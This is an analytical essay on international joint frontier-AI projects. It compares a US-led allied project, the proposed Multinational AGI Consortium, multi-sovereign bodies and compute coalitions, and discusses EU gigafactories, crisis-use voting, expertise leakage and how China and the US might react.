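People often call a joint AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. European countries founded CERN together because accelerators had become too expensive for any of them to build alone. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks this explains why countries might share the cost of AI but little else. Physics at CERN has few military uses, so rivals can work there together.

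He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies in three tiers. The tiers reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received and how early it got aircraft. His proposed AI project would bring together the US government, allied democracies and the main chip and AI companies. The data centres, and therefore the weights, would be in the United States under American guard.

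Belfield considers three voting rules: consensus, one vote for each country, and votes weighted by contribution. He expects Washington to reject them all, because it could be outvoted or deadlocked. It would more probably consult the allies and then decide itself, and an unhappy ally could leave. His list of allies covers Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia but leaves out India, Israel and the Gulf monarchies, so the project would do nothing to satisfy several of the most likely entrants.

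Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to build without Washington if it refused to share. They have Dutch lithography, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power in Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection.

Pooling the chips that middle powers already have or expect would not help much. Mistral's planned site near Paris, India's subsidised chips and the Nebius cluster in Israel together come to fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventh of what South Korea has on order. Pooling money is more promising. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia could pay for a $100 billion cluster with about 0.3 percent of their combined annual output.

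The most ambitious proposal is a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work better than people.) In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making it the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join by treaty. Members would ban large training runs at home, stop exporting AI chips to non-members, and share the benefits of the consortium's work. The model weights would stay inside an isolated facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and only a few carefully vetted researchers would work on them. *Taking control* (2023) would also have the consortium prevent illegal development elsewhere.

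Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations for everyone outside the joint project. The Emirates' Falcon 180B, released the same autumn as the proposal, had used about four times that, and 100,000 H100s can now perform 10^24 operations in seven hours. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to it. It also sets no voting rules, so a middle power would have to give up its own programme without knowing how much say it would get in return.

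A multi-sovereign variant is meant to solve this by leaving each member some control. An international body would hold most frontier compute in a few secure sites, but member states could monitor those sites and halt dangerous work themselves. This protects a small member from the body, but it also means any member could stop the project by mistake. With ten members and the 2 percent yearly error rate used earlier, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown a year would be 18 percent, though a shutdown is much easier to reverse than an attack on a data centre.

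The compute coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose is looser. Democracies, including the United States, would speed up approval of each other's investments, coordinate policy on critical minerals, and do joint research on AI safety and security, but they would not train a model together.

| Proposal | Members | Who holds the weights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led allied project | The United States, allied democracies and companies | The project, in the United States | Probably Washington, after consulting allies |
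| Multinational AGI Consortium | Any country that signs the treaty | The consortium, in an isolated facility | No voting rules proposed |
| Multi-sovereign body | Any willing country | The body, at a few secure sites | The body, though members could halt work |
| Compute coalition | Democracies | Each developer keeps its own | Each government for itself |

### What exists so far

The European Union's "gigafactories" are the closest thing middle powers have to a shared frontier cluster, and they are behind schedule. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building them. That same month, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December it was running about 100,000, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later delayed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that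 no construction had begun.

Members of a gigafactory would also share only a building and its chips, so they would still have to agree on which model to train and who would own it. Smaller joint projects settle such questions by contract. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes a language-model project led by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, in which the grant agreement gave each partner a specific role. The Technical University of Dresden, for example, handled evaluation. Such an agreement is reasonable for a research project but does little to settle who may use a model in a war.

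Political interest in cooperation has grown since the American cut-off of June 2026. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Europe that September. Although the visit was far short of a joint training run, *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) linked it to the idea that middle powers need a way around dependence on Washington.

### Who may use the model in a crisis

The Multilateral Force never settled whether partners could rely on a weapon that needed everyone's consent. Suppose that seven members each have an independent 80 percent chance of approving some use of a shared model, such as a cyberattack on an enemy's air defences. Under unanimity, the chance of approval is:

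0.8⁷ ≈ 21 percent

The figure is about 97 percent under simple majority voting. But a member could then lose a vote on its own defence, or become part of an attack it had opposed.

Unlike a missile ship, a model can be copied, so each partner could keep the weights at home. No partner could then cut off another's access, and most everyday uses would not need a vote. But the partners could not control how each used its copy, and thieves would have several places to steal it from. If the only copy stayed in the United States, an allied government would have little more security of access than Anthropic's foreign customers had in June 2026.

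Technology might offer a compromise. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Engineers could perhaps apply the same idea to dangerous uses of a finished model but not to ordinary ones. The hardware still needs development, and although it would enforce a unanimity rule, it wouldn't make agreement easier to reach.

### Whether partners learn enough to leave

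A joint project can also give a partner the expertise to start a national one. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project. The United States then stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, later led the team that built the British bomb, so the joint project helped Britain become the third nuclear state.

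Hausenloy and colleagues would guard against this by dividing researchers into separate groups, binding them to secrecy and barring them from similar work after they left. These rules would make membership less attractive, since a country would send away some of its best engineers and could not use what they learned. Belfield sees the allies' ability to leave as useful because it is their main protection against being ignored.

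The location of a joint project's data centres matters as much as the training its staff receive. A South Korean engineer who came home from a project in Texas would bring valuable knowledge but no chips. If a European gigafactory project broke up, the host country would have both the knowledge and the chips. A great power that wants to prevent new entrants would therefore prefer to keep the data centres at home, but this gives its partners the least reason to count on their share.

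### How rivals would see it

Belfield thinks a joint project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because Washington would find it hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret. The partners would also have to tell each other about every large training run, and they could pass some of that information to Beijing.

But he also expects the project to have a clear lead over any competitor, because it would include nearly all the countries that make advanced chips. He thinks this lead would let the partners take more time over safety. Under the logic of MAIM, however, a large and secure lead would give China a reason to sabotage the project.

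The Soviet reaction to the Multilateral Force suggests that a joint project's membership can matter more than its size. Two hundred missiles would have added little to the American arsenal, and Moscow was willing to accept NATO's existing arrangements, but it objected to West Germany's part in the new one. When Moscow later protested against McNamara's committee, American officials were never sure how much of the protest was sincere and how much was meant to divide the allies. In a joint AI project, Beijing would probably object most to the participation of Taiwan and Japan, which are both on Belfield's list.

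A project among middle powers alone should worry China less, since it would start well behind. The United States might dislike it more than China would. If the Netherlands and South Korea reserved chipmaking machines and memory chips for their own cluster, they would slow American companies down, and the United States could treat the project as competition even though its allies meant it as insurance.
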